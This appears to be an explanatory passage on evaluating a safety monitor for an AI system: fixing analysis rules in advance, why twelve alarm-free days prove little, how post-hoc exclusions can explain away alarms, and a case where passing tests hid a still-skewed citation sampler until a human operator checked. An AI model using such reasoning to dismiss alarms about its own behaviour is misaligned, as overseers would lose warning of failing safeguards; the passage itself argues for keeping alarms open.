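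The developers also set the rules for analysing the live period before reading its data. They decided which days would count and how to judge whether an alarm was true, and they committed to publishing the results even if nothing happened. The monitor raised no alarms in 12 days of live data, so they reported the share of correct alarms as undefined rather than claiming that the monitor had made no mistakes. Twelve days without an alarm are weak evidence in any case, because they are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as one day in five. The lack of alarms also doesn't show that there was nothing to find, because in an offline test the monitor had missed all four examples of fabrication that it had no rule for.

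Rules written after an alarm are risky because a team can find a reason to dismiss almost any alarm. Suppose refusals rise, and the alarm disappears when the team leaves out one novelist who accounts for much of the increase. Every week has a heaviest user, so removing that person only from the week with the alarm makes that week look better than the others. A fair rule would leave out the heaviest user from every week, including the weeks used to fit the baseline.

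The same developers later made this mistake themselves, despite their precautions. Their system's nightly summary had been taking nearly all its citations from a single month, because it sampled from only one end of an archive. They changed the sampling, and 22 automated tests passed. The citations then came almost entirely from August, and the developers decided that the new design was working as intended. When the human operator read the summary again, they realised that the fix had moved the sampling to the other end of the archive.

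A team will sometimes find a good reason for a new exclusion only after an alarm. It can adopt the exclusion for future alarms, then apply it when retesting the current alarm on fresh data. The current alarm should stay open until that retest is done. If the alarm suggests that a safeguard has stopped working, the team should keep the extra protection on until then.
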